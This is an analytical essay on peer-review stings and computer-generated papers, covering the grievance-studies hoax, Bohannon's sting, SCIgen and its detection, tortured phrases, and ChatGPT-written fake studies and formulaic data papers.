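A journal editor would want to know the share of submissions that succeed, because it measures how often a fake gets past one journal. Al-Gharbi uses Lindsay's count of 48 submissions and treats invitations to revise as successes, which gives 23%. He concludes that the journals filtered out junk more than three quarters of the time, and that the hoaxers were wrong to say "just about anything can be made to work". Someone worried about the published literature would care more about the share of papers that succeed, because an author needs only one journal to accept a paper.

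Twenty papers is also a small sample. The 95% confidence interval around 35% runs from about 18% to 57%, and for the 13 decided papers, the interval around 54% runs from about 29% to 77%. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula treats the papers as independent trials, but the hoaxers used what they learned from each paper to write the next.

The reviewers taught the hoaxers a lot. Lagerspetz counted 37 reviews of the 11 manuscripts that journals sent out for review. The reviews averaged 1,037 words and included 97 suggestions for further reading. One manuscript went through six reviews before the journal accepted it, and a reviewer remarked that the authors had followed the comments unusually carefully.

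Acceptance is also an unreliable sign of quality, even for genuine papers. In *Peer-review practices of psychological journals*, the psychologists Peters and Ceci (1982) resubmitted 12 published articles to the psychology journals that had printed them, using invented names and institutions such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential". Organizations and Markets' *Blind Review Blindly Reviewing itself* (2013) quotes the results from their abstract. The journals had published the originals only 18 to 32 months earlier, but just three of the 38 editors and reviewers recognised a resubmission. The other nine articles went through review, and the journals rejected eight of them. Sixteen of the 18 referees recommended against publication, often citing "serious methodological flaws".

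Peters and Ceci's result may show that reviewers favour famous institutions, as many readers believe, but chance could also explain it. A journal that rejects 80% of submissions by lottery will also reject about seven of every nine articles that it has accepted before. Peters and Ceci couldn't easily separate the effect of prestige from luck, because resubmitting the articles under the original names would have revealed the test. Either way, a single acceptance is a poor measure of a journal's standards, since the same journal might have rejected the same paper on another day.

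### From one journal to a whole field

Critics have often denied that the hoaxed journal represented its field. Lagerspetz notes that *Social Text* was outside the mainstream of cultural studies and had no peer review. The journal that published Lindsay and Boghossian's 2017 paper on the conceptual penis was even less representative, since it had no direct link to gender studies. An anonymous benefactor paid the fee. *NORMA*, a Nordic journal of masculinity studies and the only gender-studies journal involved, had already rejected the paper.

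The later project aimed at better journals. One of the hoaxers told Ngo (2018), in *Writers Behind Grievance Studies Hoax Address Criticisms*, that anyone who wants to criticise feminist geography should go to its top journal. That is fair, and *Gender, Place & Culture* was such a journal. But according to Lagerspetz, across the whole project the journals that accepted papers had a mean impact factor of 0.891, compared with 1.583 for those that rejected them.

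The hoaxers themselves have objected to judging a field hastily. In Areo's *The Anatomies of Two Academic Scandals* (2019), they discussed a science in which lazy reviewers passed a bad paper in 2004 and later papers built on it. They asked why anyone would jump from that to "wondering if an entire science is 'corrupt'".

### Why a comparison group matters

The grievance-studies hoaxers sent no comparable set of papers to journals in other fields, so their result can't show whether gender studies journals accept bad papers more readily than other journals do. If chemistry journals had also accepted seven of 20 equally bad papers, the result would be a finding about peer review in general, whereas if they had accepted none, it would suggest a problem in gender studies. Times Higher Education's *What the ‘grievance studies’ hoax is really about* makes this objection, and so did Sarah Richardson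 of Harvard, whom Encyclopedia.pub quotes. It also quotes a writer in Slate who thought the same sting would have worked on "almost any empirical discipline", a claim as untested as the hoaxers' own.

Lindsay dismissed the objection in the interview with Ngo, asking "What on earth would a control group be for" if the aim was to test grievance studies and not all of scholarship. He is right if the claim is only that some of these journals accept bad papers, because seven examples are enough to show that. But the hoaxers' essay in Areo also says that peer review works extremely well in most fields and is inadequate in grievance studies. They tested only grievance studies, so they have no results from other fields to support that comparison.

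The project accidentally allowed a rough comparison between fields. The sociologist Gabriel Rossman, whom al-Gharbi quotes, noted that sociology journals rejected all six papers they received, while journals of gender and cultural studies accepted or invited revisions to 11 out of 15. If both groups of journals were equally easy to fool, a difference that large would occur by chance only about four times in 1,000. Rossman concluded that the problem lies in "fields that end in 'studies'". Al-Gharbi doubts this. The hoaxers knew the literature on gender much better than they knew sociology, where the leading journals strongly favour statistics. The sociology journals may have had higher standards or just received worse imitations. A fair comparison would need fakes of equal quality in each field, ideally judged beforehand by specialists from that field.

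A comparison between fields would also need more papers. If journals in another field accepted three of 20 fakes, compared with seven of 20 in grievance studies, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 27% of the time even if both fields were equally likely to accept a fake. A tester would need about 73 papers in each field to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between acceptance rates of 35% and 15%.

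A different kind of control would be to send honest papers to the same journals. If a journal accepts 35% of both fake and sound papers, its reviewers can't tell them apart, but if it accepts 35% of the fakes and 80% of the sound papers, they usually can. Al-Gharbi expects the hoaxers would have found such a difference if they had looked for it. He points out that social scientists had been sending problematic papers to journals under false names since at least 1975, usually with a control group and often in their own fields.

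Sending out more fakes doesn't help unless some go to a comparison group. In 2013 John Bohannon, a journalist at *Science*, ran a much larger sting, targeting 304 open-access publishers with a bogus scientific paper (Retraction Watch, *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers*, 2013). Of these publishers, 167 came from the Directory of Open Access Journals, 121 came from a list of possible predatory publishers kept by the librarian Jeffrey Beall, and 16 were on both lists.

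By the time *Science* went to press, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it. Another 20 were still considering it, and 29 seemed to be abandoned websites. Of the 255 journals that had decided, 62% accepted it, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 67%. *PLOS ONE*, a large, well-known open-access journal, rejected the paper and was the only one to flag its potential ethical problems, according to infoDOCKET's *Scholarly Publishing* (2013).

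Bohannon's estimate is far more precise than anything from the grievance-studies project, and it is strong evidence that many open-access journals did little or no reviewing. But he didn't send the paper to any subscription journals. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Open Access Sting Reveals Deception, Missed Opportunities* (2013) explains that this makes it impossible to say that open-access journals vet papers worse than subscription journals do. *The Science Peer Review Sting*, a comment on the study, suggests repeating it with subscription journals, perhaps matched for field, age and impact factor. Its author expected, plausibly, that the open-access journals would still do worse because so many of them depended on authors' fees.

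*Predatory Journals Hit By 'Star Wars' Sting* (Neuroskeptic, 2017) describes a smaller sting in 2017 that shows what a blatant fake can establish. Neuroskeptic, a pseudonymous blogger, wrote a paper under the names Lucas McGeorge and Annette Kin about "midi-chlorians", the microscopic creatures that give the Jedi their powers in the *Star Wars* films. Neuroskeptic took most of the text from Wikipedia's article on mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, and admitted this in the paper. A passage on diabetes breaks into a monologue from one of the films.

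Neuroskeptic sent a hoax paper about "midichlorians" to nine journals that had been spamming scientists. Pappas (2017) reports in *Mitochondria or Midi-Chlorians* that four accepted it and three rejected it. Three of the four published it without receiving a fee. One of the remaining two journals asked for "midichlorians" to be changed to "mitochondria". Someone at the other got the joke and asked for a citation to "Palpatine, et al. 1980", after the villain of the *Star Wars* films.

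Neuroskeptic's paper was certainly worthless, and anyone who read it would have known. But Neuroskeptic had picked the journals because they already looked predatory, so the result doesn't show how other journals review papers. In a passage quoted in Retraction Watch's *May the sting be with you* (2017), Neuroskeptic agreed that the sting didn't prove scientific publishing was hopelessly broken, only that some journals that advertise peer review have no meaningful review.

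### Deceived reviewers and a polluted record

Hoaxers take up the time of people who never agreed to take part. According to Lagerspetz, reviewers wrote about 38,000 words of advice on the grievance-studies papers. Ann Garry, an editor at *Hypatia*, said that referees put great effort into writing meaningful reviews and that fraudulent submissions violate "many ethical and academic norms". Nicholas Mazza, who edits the *Journal of Poetry Therapy*, granted that the hoaxers had made a valuable point about checking authors but called their research flawed and unethical. Both editors' comments come from the *New York Times*, as cited by Encyclopedia.pub.

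Published hoaxes also damage the public record. Al-Gharbi worries more about the phony data than about the false names, since other researchers could have cited the papers in good faith before anyone knew they were fake. In most of the earlier experiments, researchers withdrew their fakes after acceptance and before publication, but the grievance-studies hoaxers let theirs go to print. Al-Gharbi sees some use in this, because editors find it harder to dismiss a critic as ignorant of their field once they have published and honoured the critic's work. However, an acceptance letter and the reviewers' reports would have shown nearly as much.

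The hoaxers defended deception as necessary to the investigation, but thought it had limits. In their essay in Areo, they said they felt that keeping up the pretence had become "outright lying" once journalists and two journals were asking for proof that the authors existed. They also argued that the public had a strong interest in the result, because bad scholarship on race and gender harms the people it is supposed to help. Critics such as Spruce and colleagues saw the project as part of a longer history of political attacks on gender studies. These views are compatible, since a hoax can expose real faults in a field and also help people who want to close its departments.

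Lagerspetz and al-Gharbi both object to the project's anonymous funding. Pluckrose answered that backers have a right to privacy, and that the money could not have influenced the journals' decisions. Al-Gharbi accepts the second point but notes that donors could have influenced which fields the hoaxers chose and how they presented the results. Lagerspetz also cites one of the hoaxers' rejected papers, which argued as a joke that hoaxes on unethical fields are justified and hoaxes on ethical ones are not. The hoaxers called this a blatant double standard, and Lagerspetz thinks it describes their own attitude.

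The biologist Bret Weinstein argued that whether the hoaxers behaved well is a separate question from what their experiment reveals. He is right that their conduct doesn't change the evidence, but a hoax that proves little is harder to justify, because the main excuse for deceiving reviewers is that the public learns something. Adding a comparison group and withdrawing papers on acceptance would have made the project more informative and less harmful, though a comparison group would also have taken up more of the reviewers' time.

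### The Portland State ruling

Boghossian was the only one of the three with a university post, so he alone faced an employer's inquiry. In late December 2018 Mark McLellan, Portland State's vice president for research, wrote to him about the ethics board's ruling and called the unapproved research "a clear violation of the policies of your employer". Reason's *Portland State University Says Hoax 'Grievance Studies' Experiment Violated Research Ethics* (2019) quotes the letter and argues that firing Boghossian over it would threaten academic freedom.

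In July 2019 Portland State barred Boghossian from sponsored research and research on people, according to The College Fix's *Portland State bans professor from research for getting ‘grievance studies’ hoaxes published*. The final result cleared him of plagiarism, fabrication, falsification and mistreating animals, and upheld only the violation concerning human subjects, as The Daily Wire, a conservative news site, reported. The fabrication outcome is more surprising than the ban, because a committee had earlier called the dog-park article an unambiguous example of fabrication. *Research misconduct findings for hoax articles prompt disciplinary review*, in the student newspaper PSU Vanguard, defines fabrication as "making up data or results and reporting them". The dog-park paper fits that definition, whether or not the hoaxers planned to confess.

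Boghossian's defenders mostly disputed that editors and reviewers count as human subjects. The College Fix's *Scholars blast Portland State for discipline against professor for ‘stress-testing’ publishing standards* quotes the view that they "have never been considered part of human subjects research". Al-Gharbi argued that philosophers have a long tradition of hoaxes and almost never ask an ethics board first. He thought Boghossian had probably made an honest mistake and done no serious harm. But the hoaxers had publicly called the project a study, an experiment and a "reflexive ethnography", and had presented its results as data, so it's awkward to deny to an ethics board that it was research.

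Lindsay and Pluckrose wrote in Areo that they "obviously" could not have sought approval or consent. They have a point about consent, because a reviewer who knows that a paper is fake can't be tested with it. Lagerspetz notes that research ethics allows for such cases, provided the experiment doesn't harm the people deceived. But the hoaxers could have asked the university's board for approval without telling any journal. Al-Gharbi found it highly plausible that the board would have refused for political reasons, but the hoaxers never applied.

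## Programs that write nonsense papers, and how they were caught

The grievance-studies hoaxers did almost the equivalent of four full-time jobs to write twenty papers. SCIgen, by contrast, is a program that generates complete but meaningless computer-science papers on request, with graphs, figures and references. Three MIT graduate students, Jeremy Stribling, Dan Aguayo and Max Krohn, spent a week or two writing it in 2005. They were tired of conferences spamming them with invitations and decided to send gibberish to one, according to MIT News' *How three MIT students fooled the world of scientific journals*.

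The World Multiconference on Systemics, Cybernetics and Informatics accepted the students' paper, "Rooter: A Methodology for the Typical Unification of Access Points and Redundancy", without review. The acceptance therefore shows how little the organisers required, but not what referees would have noticed. MIT News reported at the time that a second generated paper was not accepted. The conference withdrew the students' invitation after they revealed the hoax. They went anyway, rented a room in the same building and gave randomly generated talks while wearing fake moustaches.

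### How a grammar writes a paper

SCIgen uses a context-free grammar, which is a set of rules for replacing placeholders. Each rule names a placeholder and lists what may go in its place: words, more placeholders or a mixture. The program starts with one placeholder and keeps making random replacements until only words remain. Three rules are enough to show how this works:

1. SENTENCE → We use THING to show that THING is QUALITY.
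2. THING → encryption, *or* model checking, *or* QUALITY THING
3. QUALITY → lossless, *or* optimal, *or* omniscient

The first rule gives "We use THING to show that THING is QUALITY." Suppose the program replaces the first THING with the third option, QUALITY THING, and fills that in with "omniscient" and "encryption". It then replaces the second THING with "model checking" and the last QUALITY with "lossless". The result is "We use omniscient encryption to show that model checking is lossless." The program made five choices among three options each, so if the options are equally likely, this sentence has a probability of (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 243. Sentences have no maximum length, because the second rule can replace a THING with a phrase that contains another THING, as in "optimal lossless omniscient encryption".

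Every sentence these rules produce is grammatical because a person wrote the template. But the rules are "context-free", which means the program fills each placeholder without regard to the words around it. Its choice for the second THING doesn't depend on the first, so nothing connects encryption with model checking. A language model, by contrast, bases each word on all the words before it.

SCIgen has far more rules, but they work the same way. *Detection of computer generated papers in scientific literature* (Labbé, Labbé and Portet) lists some of its opening templates, such as "The SCI_ACT is a SCI_ADJ SCI_PROBLEM." Much of the finished text is therefore human writing, which helps it look natural. Other rules arrange the sections in the usual order, from abstract to bibliography. In *Algorithmic Detection of Computer Generated Text*, Lavoie and Krishnamoorthy (2010) judged the papers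 practically indistinguishable from real ones until a reader who knows the subject tries to understand them.

Nate Eldredge later used some of SCIgen's code to write Mathgen, which writes nonsense mathematics papers. According to its page, the program uses a basic template whose blanks may contain further blanks. There is also a version for physics.

### From a prank to the publishers' databases

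In 2010, Cyril Labbé, a computer scientist in Grenoble, used SCIgen to try to fool Google Scholar and give an invented scientist, Ike Antkare, a high h-index. This common measure of a researcher's standing is the largest number h such that h of the researcher's papers have at least h citations each. As Labbé explained in *One of the great stars in the scientific firmament*, he generated 100 papers that each cited all 100. Google Scholar listed a paper only if it cited something already listed, so he made one more fake paper that cited only real work, and added a reference to it in each of the others.

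Antkare's h-index should have been 100, and tools using Google Scholar's data put it at 94. That made him the 21st most cited scientist, ahead of Einstein, who had 84. No editor or referee had seen the papers, but Labbé had shown that citations in meaningless text can raise an h-index. He pointed out that anyone could do the same with a real person's name.

Labbé then looked for generated papers that publishers were selling. He found more than 120 in over 30 conference proceedings from 2008 to 2013, according to Scientific American's *Publishers Withdraw More than 120 Gibberish Science and Engineering Papers*, a reprint of a report in *Nature*. Springer had published 16 of them and IEEE the rest. In one paper, the authors promised to disprove that spreadsheets can be made "knowledge-based, empathic, and compact".

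It's unclear how many of these papers were hoaxes. One author told Labbé he had submitted his paper to test a conference, but didn't answer further questions. Another man said he first learned of the paper under his name when the organisers contacted his university. If so, it was falsely attributed to him. Most of the named authors and editors never replied.

Springer announced in February 2014 that it would take down the nonsense papers it had published and leave a notice in their place. In a statement quoted in Retraction Watch's *Unfortunately, scientific publishing is not immune to fraud and mistakes* (2014), Springer said the papers would be "removed, not retracted, since they are all nonsense". IEEE also took its papers down, but its web pages gave no explanation.

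All of these papers were in databases that charge for access. Labbé therefore saw little evidence that open-access publishers review less strictly than subscription publishers. Bohannon's sting couldn't test that comparison, because no subscription journal received the paper. However, nobody knows how many generated papers conferences rejected, so Labbé's finds don't give an acceptance rate to compare with Bohannon's 62%.

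The clean-up was far from complete. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse, and Labbé later searched the literature for word sequences typical of SCIgen. After discarding false alarms, which made up about one in six of the papers flagged, they had 243 SCIgen papers from 19 publishers, as they report in *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature* (2021). Publishers had formally retracted 12 and silently removed 34, but were still offering the other 197 without warning. Such papers are rare, at an estimated 75 per million in computing. Some contained nonsense text but cited genuine works, which means someone had edited the references to raise real people's citation counts, just as Labbé had raised Antkare's.

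In February 2021 IOP Publishing said it was retracting five computer-generated papers published between 2018 and 2020 in a conference series on earth and environmental science. Some came from SCIgen and others from Mathgen, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracting five papers because of clear evidence* (2021). Their titles included "Newton Categories for a Solvable Element" and "Neural Networks Considered Harmful". An outside whistleblower had alerted the publisher, although software for detecting such papers had been freely available for six years.

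IOP's notices gave "clear evidence that it was computer generated" as the reason for retraction. That is enough to retract a SCIgen paper, because the program takes in no measurements and so can't report a study. It would be a poor reason to retract a paper that a language model drafted from real results.

### Catching a grammar by counting words

Labbé's main method ignores meaning and compares how often each word occurs in two texts. For texts A and B of equal length, the inter-textual distance is

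D(A, B) = Σ |Fᵢ(A) − Fᵢ(B)| / (N(A) + N(B)),

where Fᵢ(A) is the number of times word i occurs in A, N(A) is the total number of words in A, and the sum runs over every word found in either text. The distance is 0 if both texts use the same words equally often and 1 if they have no words in common. If one text is longer, its counts are first scaled down to the length of the other.

Take two ten-word products of the toy grammar:

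- A: "We use encryption to show that model checking is lossless."
- B: "We use model checking to show that encryption is optimal."

Nine words occur once in each text and add nothing to the sum. "Lossless" occurs only in A and "optimal" only in B, so each adds 1, and the distance is 2/20 = 0.1. The method and the thing supposedly proved are swapped in B, but this doesn't affect the distance because the formula ignores word order. A person describing a real fault might write, "We show that the program fails when two users connect." This sentence shares only "we", "show" and "that" with A. Each has seven words that the other lacks, so the distance is 14/20 = 0.7.

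Real papers are much longer, which helps the detector. SCIgen chooses templates and buzzwords at random, but over thousands of words each turns up about as often as its rule dictates. Any two SCIgen papers therefore have similar word frequencies, whatever their titles. These frequencies vary more between papers written by people, who differ in subject, habits and vocabulary.

Labbé and colleagues grouped the texts by joining the two closest, calculating the average distance from that pair to every other text, joining the next closest, and continuing until all the texts were in a single tree. The texts included 12 SCIgen papers and 12 real computer-science papers. The SCIgen papers formed a separate branch, at an average distance of 0.62 from the real ones, as if one author had written them all on the same topic. They also had a smaller vocabulary, with an average of 1,539 different words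 in a 10,000-word stretch, compared with 2,178 in the real papers. Their sentences were shorter, averaging 13.7 words compared with 17.3, and more uniform in length.

The same experiment included a generator that the method couldn't catch, a Markov chain based on Barack Obama's State of the Union addresses. It picks each word according to how often that word followed the previous few words in the speeches. Its output includes the phrase "extend tax credits to drink, honey", which no attentive reader would take for a speech. But because its word counts came from the real speeches, the method put its two samples on the same branch as them. SCIgen's papers, by contrast, are grammatical enough to get past a careless reader but easy to catch by counting words.

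Springer paid for a doctoral student in Labbé's group to turn the research into a tool, SciDetect, and released it free in March 2015. The software compares a submitted file with a collection of known fakes from SCIgen, Mathgen and the physics generator, according to the company's announcement, *Springer and Université Joseph Fourier release SciDetect to discover fake scientific papers* (2015). It measures inter-textual distance and classifies a text by its nearest neighbour, according to *A Benchmark Corpus for the Detection of Automatically Generated Text* (2022). Users can adjust the thresholds. A looser threshold catches more fakes, including some that an author has edited, but also flags more genuine papers.

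A forger can also put a few generated paragraphs into an otherwise ordinary paper, where they hardly affect the overall counts. According to *Springer Nature and Université Grenoble Alpes release free enhanced integrity software* (2022), the successor program, PySciDetect, can find smaller passages than the original could. The program still compares submissions with known fakes.

### Tortured phrases

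Many authors who pad a paper start with someone else's text. Plagiarism checkers look for matching strings of words, so some authors run the copied text through software that replaces words with synonyms. The software also replaces words inside technical terms, which makes the terms meaningless. In *Tortured phrases*, Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) gave these garbled terms their name and collected examples from published papers.

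| Printed in a paper | Standard term |
|---|---|
| counterfeit consciousness | artificial intelligence |
| profound neural organization | deep neural network |
| arbitrary timberland | random forest |
| subterranean insect settlement | ant colony |
| leftover vitality | remaining energy |
| individual computerized collaborator | personal digital assistant |

In May 2021 they searched a large academic database for 30 such phrases. *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, a long-established Elsevier journal, had the most hits. Its median time from submission to acceptance had fallen from 161 days in the 2018–2020 volumes to 25 days in early 2021. One block of 30 papers had the same submission, revision and acceptance dates, to within a day. Independently of the wording, these dates suggest that the editors were barely checking what they accepted.

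A tortured phrase is good evidence that software altered the text and that nobody who knew the subject read it carefully afterwards. It's weaker evidence that the research is fake. Cabanac and colleagues thought that translation software might have produced some of the phrases, and an author could have done a real experiment and padded only the introduction. Some phrases, such as "enormous information", are legitimate in some papers but replace a standard term, in this case "big data", in others. In *Decontamination of the scientific literature* (2022), Cabanac calls the phrases "tips" that direct attention to suspect papers.

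Cabanac's Problematic Paper Screener automatically searches about 130 million articles every week for known tortured phrases, traces of SCIgen and other warning signs, which its makers call fingerprints. People then check the hits and post their concerns on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) points out that this human check is necessary because the screener is likely to flag that paper too, just for quoting tortured phrases.

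The list of phrases has grown from 30 to 6,545, according to the screener's page *Fingerprints used to Screen the Scientific Literature*. By early 2025 the screener had found nearly 19,000 papers with at least five tortured phrases each and had contributed to more than 1,000 retractions, its makers reported in *Problematic Paper Screener*, an article in The Conversation.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

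"Vegetative electron microscopy", one of the screener's best-known fingerprints, probably didn't come from a synonym program. No such technique exists, though scanning electron microscopy is a standard way to photograph very small things. A Russian chemist who uses a pseudonym noticed the phrase in a paper and reported it on PubPeer in November 2022. By February 2025 a search found it in nearly two dozen articles, according to Retraction Watch. Alexander Magazinov, one of the three people who named tortured phrases, had found some articles with the phrase earlier, and most of those had authors from Iran.

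Magazinov suggested that the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" came from a bad scan. A 1959 article printed in two columns has "vegetative" on the left directly opposite "electron microscopy" on the right. Software that read straight across the page would have joined them. A language model might then have learned the phrase and put it into generated text, which a network of Iranian fraudsters copied from paper to paper.

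Readers of Retraction Watch suggested a simpler explanation: the Persian words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot, so a typing slip or a misreading by translation software could turn one into the other. One reader also found the phrase in the online abstract of a 2020 paper, published before ChatGPT existed. Magazinov's theory is still possible, since earlier language models were available by then. But the Persian explanation is more likely, because it accounts for the Iranian authors and doesn't require a model to have picked up a scanning error from one old article. Copying may explain some of the later cases.

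If the phrase began as a mistranslation, an honest author who had done real microscopy could have used it. Springer Nature retracted the paper that the chemist had noticed, but it had other reasons, including a compromised review process and irrelevant references. The paper also matched an advertisement for authorship on the messaging service Telegram. Another publisher, MDPI, corrected "vegetative" to "scanning" in a different paper and did not retract it.

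Elsevier defended a third paper, saying that its editor accepted "vegetative electron microscopy" as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". This defence is hard to believe because the paper was about cellulose made by bacteria, which are not vegetation. Elsevier could more easily have asked the authors for the original images.

### When the tool changes

IOP has retracted papers containing tortured phrases in large batches. In 2022 it withdrew 350 papers from two conference proceedings, citing "systematic manipulation of the publication process", according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts 350 papers at once* (2022). In October 2026 Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’* (2026) reported nearly 100 more from three of IOP's conference series, though its figures for the individual series add up to 80. One of the papers used "savvy lattices" and "shrewd homes" for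 smart grids and smart homes.

By 21 September 2026, IOP had retracted 335 (76%) of the 438 tortured articles that the screener attributed to it, according to *Retraction Rate of the Tortured Articles*, a table kept by Cabanac's laboratory, IRIT. The rate was 91% at PLOS and 54% at Frontiers. Some publishers' true rates are higher because they mark retractions on their own websites without updating the shared records that the table uses.

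All of these methods work only after somebody has identified the patterns a tool leaves in its text. *A Benchmark Corpus for the Detection of Automatically Generated Text* notes that Cabanac and Labbé's search for SCIgen can find only papers written by a grammar. A phrase joins the screener's list only after a reader has found it strange and reported it. The list is public so that publishers can check manuscripts against it, but a paper mill can also download it and replace "arbitrary timberland" with "random forest" before submitting. A newer rewriting program may not change the term at all. If the screener starts finding fewer tortured papers, authors could have stopped copying, or their software could have improved.

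## How language models imitate a journal's articles

The software that turned "random forest" into "arbitrary timberland" replaced words one at a time without regard to the subject. A language model rarely makes that mistake, because in a paper on machine learning "forest" is often the most probable word after "random".

A machine-written paper gets its structure, tone and citation habits in the same way. The context for each new token includes the user's request and everything written so far. If the request names a medical journal, the probabilities shift towards the kind of text that appeared with that name in training. After the heading "Results", they shift again towards percentages and past-tense verbs. A component called attention weights each earlier token by its relevance, so "placebo" in the title can affect a sentence 2,000 words later.

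The form of a paper is easy to learn because papers repeat it. Medical articles report patients' consent in almost the same words and almost the same place, and many end by asking for larger studies. The findings aren't predictable in this way. Imagine two trials of the same drug whose reports are identical up to the first sentence of the results. The drug halved the number of heart attacks in one trial and did nothing in the other. A model that has only the text up to that point will give the same probabilities for the next sentence in both cases. If C is the context, D is the data and R is the result that the model writes, then

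P(R | C, D) = P(R | C).

A study's data can affect the text a language model generates only if somebody puts them into the context or if the training text already included a report of that study.

Models fill in authors' names in the same way. Researchers at Samsung and the University of Warsaw found two invented people, Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, in hundreds of machine-written documents, according to beSpacific's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* (2026). The pair appeared as volcano experts, astronauts, podcast hosts and academic co-authors. 404 Media reported, in an article of the same title, that Vasquez was especially common in text from Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4. Either name looks ordinary on a single paper, so the pattern is visible only when many documents are compared.

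### Abstracts in the style of named journals

The first tests of journal imitation came within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts* (Gao, Howard and colleagues, 2023) gave the chatbot the titles of 50 recent articles from five leading medical journals and asked for an abstract in each journal's style. Only eight of the 50 abstracts had the right headings for their journal. *JAMA* uses headings such as "Design, Setting, and Participants", while *Nature Medicine* prints a single paragraph with none. ChatGPT had probably learned the headings most common across medicine better than the rules of any one journal.

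The numbers of patients that ChatGPT invented were more convincing. On a logarithmic scale, they correlated at 0.76 with the numbers in the real abstracts, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. ChatGPT had no information about the patients, but the titles named the diseases, and studies of high blood pressure usually enrol far more people than studies of monkeypox. A realistic sample size is therefore poor evidence that a study took place.

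Four members of the research team then read a mixture of real and generated abstracts, knowing that some were fake. They caught 34 of the 50 fakes and wrongly flagged seven of the 50 real ones. Gao and colleagues thought they had probably underestimated what ChatGPT could do, because they used only its first answer to a single fixed request.

Another early test, *Comparisons of Quality, Correctness, and Similarity Between ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Abstracts*, used 30 papers from *Nature*, *Genome Biology* and *Biological Psychiatry*. The researchers gave the model each paper without its abstract and asked it to write a new one in the same style. Eight experts rated the generated abstracts 4.72 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.09 for the originals. The gap was 4.33 points for abstracts with no set format, but minimal for those with four fixed subheadings. Journals that require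 a template may therefore be easier to imitate.

### Four products

Machine-written papers differ in where their results come from, and it helps to separate four kinds.

| Product | Source of the results | Did the study take place? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented study | The model's guesses | No |
| Formulaic analysis of public data | Real measurements that anyone can download | Yes, though the analysis may be worthless |
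| Rewritten published paper | Somebody else's paper, sometimes with altered numbers | Somebody else's did |
| Automated experiment | A program that ran the experiment | Yes |

### Invented studies

*Artificial Intelligence Can Generate Fraudulent but Authentic-Looking Scientific Medical Articles* (Májovský, Černý and colleagues, 2023) describes how neurosurgeons in Prague and their colleagues used ChatGPT to produce a complete invented study in about an hour. They chose *PLOS Medicine* as the target journal, and the chatbot proposed a trial to suit it. The invented trial tested deep brain stimulation, which uses electrodes implanted in the brain, on people whose depression had resisted other treatments. The article ran to 1,992 words and had 17 references. The neurosurgeon using ChatGPT gave only general instructions and corrected nothing.

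Three specialists then reviewed the article. The psychiatrist said the study could be considered groundbreaking, because the largest similar studies had only 25 subjects and no placebo group. However, far more of the invented patients got better than existing evidence would suggest. The statistician found that the tests suited the design, but that the averages in one table differed from those in the text. The neurosurgeon noticed that the paper had no ethics approval number and didn't say whether the trial was registered.

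The references had the most serious faults. Of the 17, nine were correct, four didn't exist, two didn't fit the context, one was a duplicate and one had the wrong identifier. All were in the format that *PLOS Medicine* requires. Májovský and colleagues thought an expert would need to improve the article before it was submitted. They never submitted it, so their test doesn't show whether the journal's editors would have believed it.

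Diago submitted an invented study on obstetric mathematics, written by ChatGPT, which led to an invoice for $2,949. The invitation had come in August 2025 from a "Henry Jackson", who wasn't on the journal's list of staff. Diago replied in October with an abstract on a new discipline called "Gyneco-Obstetric Algebraic Didactics". It included an "Ovary-Function Theorem" and a "Cervix-Dilation Equation", and claimed that putting the Fibonacci sequence into charts of labour gave patients "mild cravings for prime numbers". The office asked for the full article. ChatGPT wrote six pages in a few minutes, reporting experiments on 60 pregnant women, according to Briefly's *The prime numbers of pregnant women*.

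Diago sent the manuscript from a real university email address under the name Pascual Chiago. Nine days later, someone using the name Susan Lee demanded a response within 24 hours to reviews that Diago had never received. The reviews then arrived in six identical emails. They described the manuscript as "fairly written and interesting" and included requests for citations to chemistry journals unrelated to childbirth or teaching. A reader of Diago's account noticed that all four suggested papers shared an author. Somebody may have been using the review process to collect citations, though the reader warned against concluding that this author was involved.

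The payment reminder was signed "Robbie Williams". Diago answered with references to the singer's songs and a fake receipt from the "CheatBank of Spain", then stopped replying and revealed the hoax in January 2026 in a guest post for Retraction Watch. A reader reported there that OpenAlex, a large database of scholarly work, had already listed the paper and counted two of its citations. The journal had also printed the hoax's title at the top of every page of an unrelated article in the same issue. In March 2026 Diago was still getting requests for money, and two more obstetrics journals had invited Dr Chiago to contribute.

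The hoax adds little to what earlier stings had established about such journals. Four journals accepted Neuroskeptic's *Star Wars* paper, written without a language model, in 2017, while Diago tried only one journal, which already looked predatory. The hoax also doesn't show how convincing ChatGPT's writing is, since the journal might have accepted a SCIgen paper just as readily. Diago didn't think AI was needed to prove the point. But the hoax does show how little work a sting now takes, and how quickly a fake in an obscure journal can enter a database that researchers use.

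### Formulaic analyses of public data

The data in a formulaic paper can be real and honestly reported. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews and examines around 10,000 people in each two-year round, and anyone can download the results. A typical formulaic paper reports a link between one possible cause, such as vitamin D in the blood, and one illness, such as depression. An author can then write a similar paper about a different pair.

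Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, found 341 formulaic papers in 147 journals. An average of four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, followed by 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 by 9 October.

The main statistical danger is that someone who makes enough comparisons will find links by chance. Researchers usually call a result significant if a link at least that strong would appear less than 5% of the time when no real link exists. The latest survey round has more than 700 variables. If 700 variables had no real link to depression, someone who tested them all would still expect about 35 significant results, and could write a paper on each.

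Twenty-eight of the papers linked depression to one factor or another. Suchak and colleagues treated them as 28 tests of the same data and applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false findings. It ranks the *m* results from the smallest *p*-value (the probability of a result at least that strong if there were no link) to the largest, and adjusts each one:

adjusted *p* = *p* × *m* × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*) / rank.

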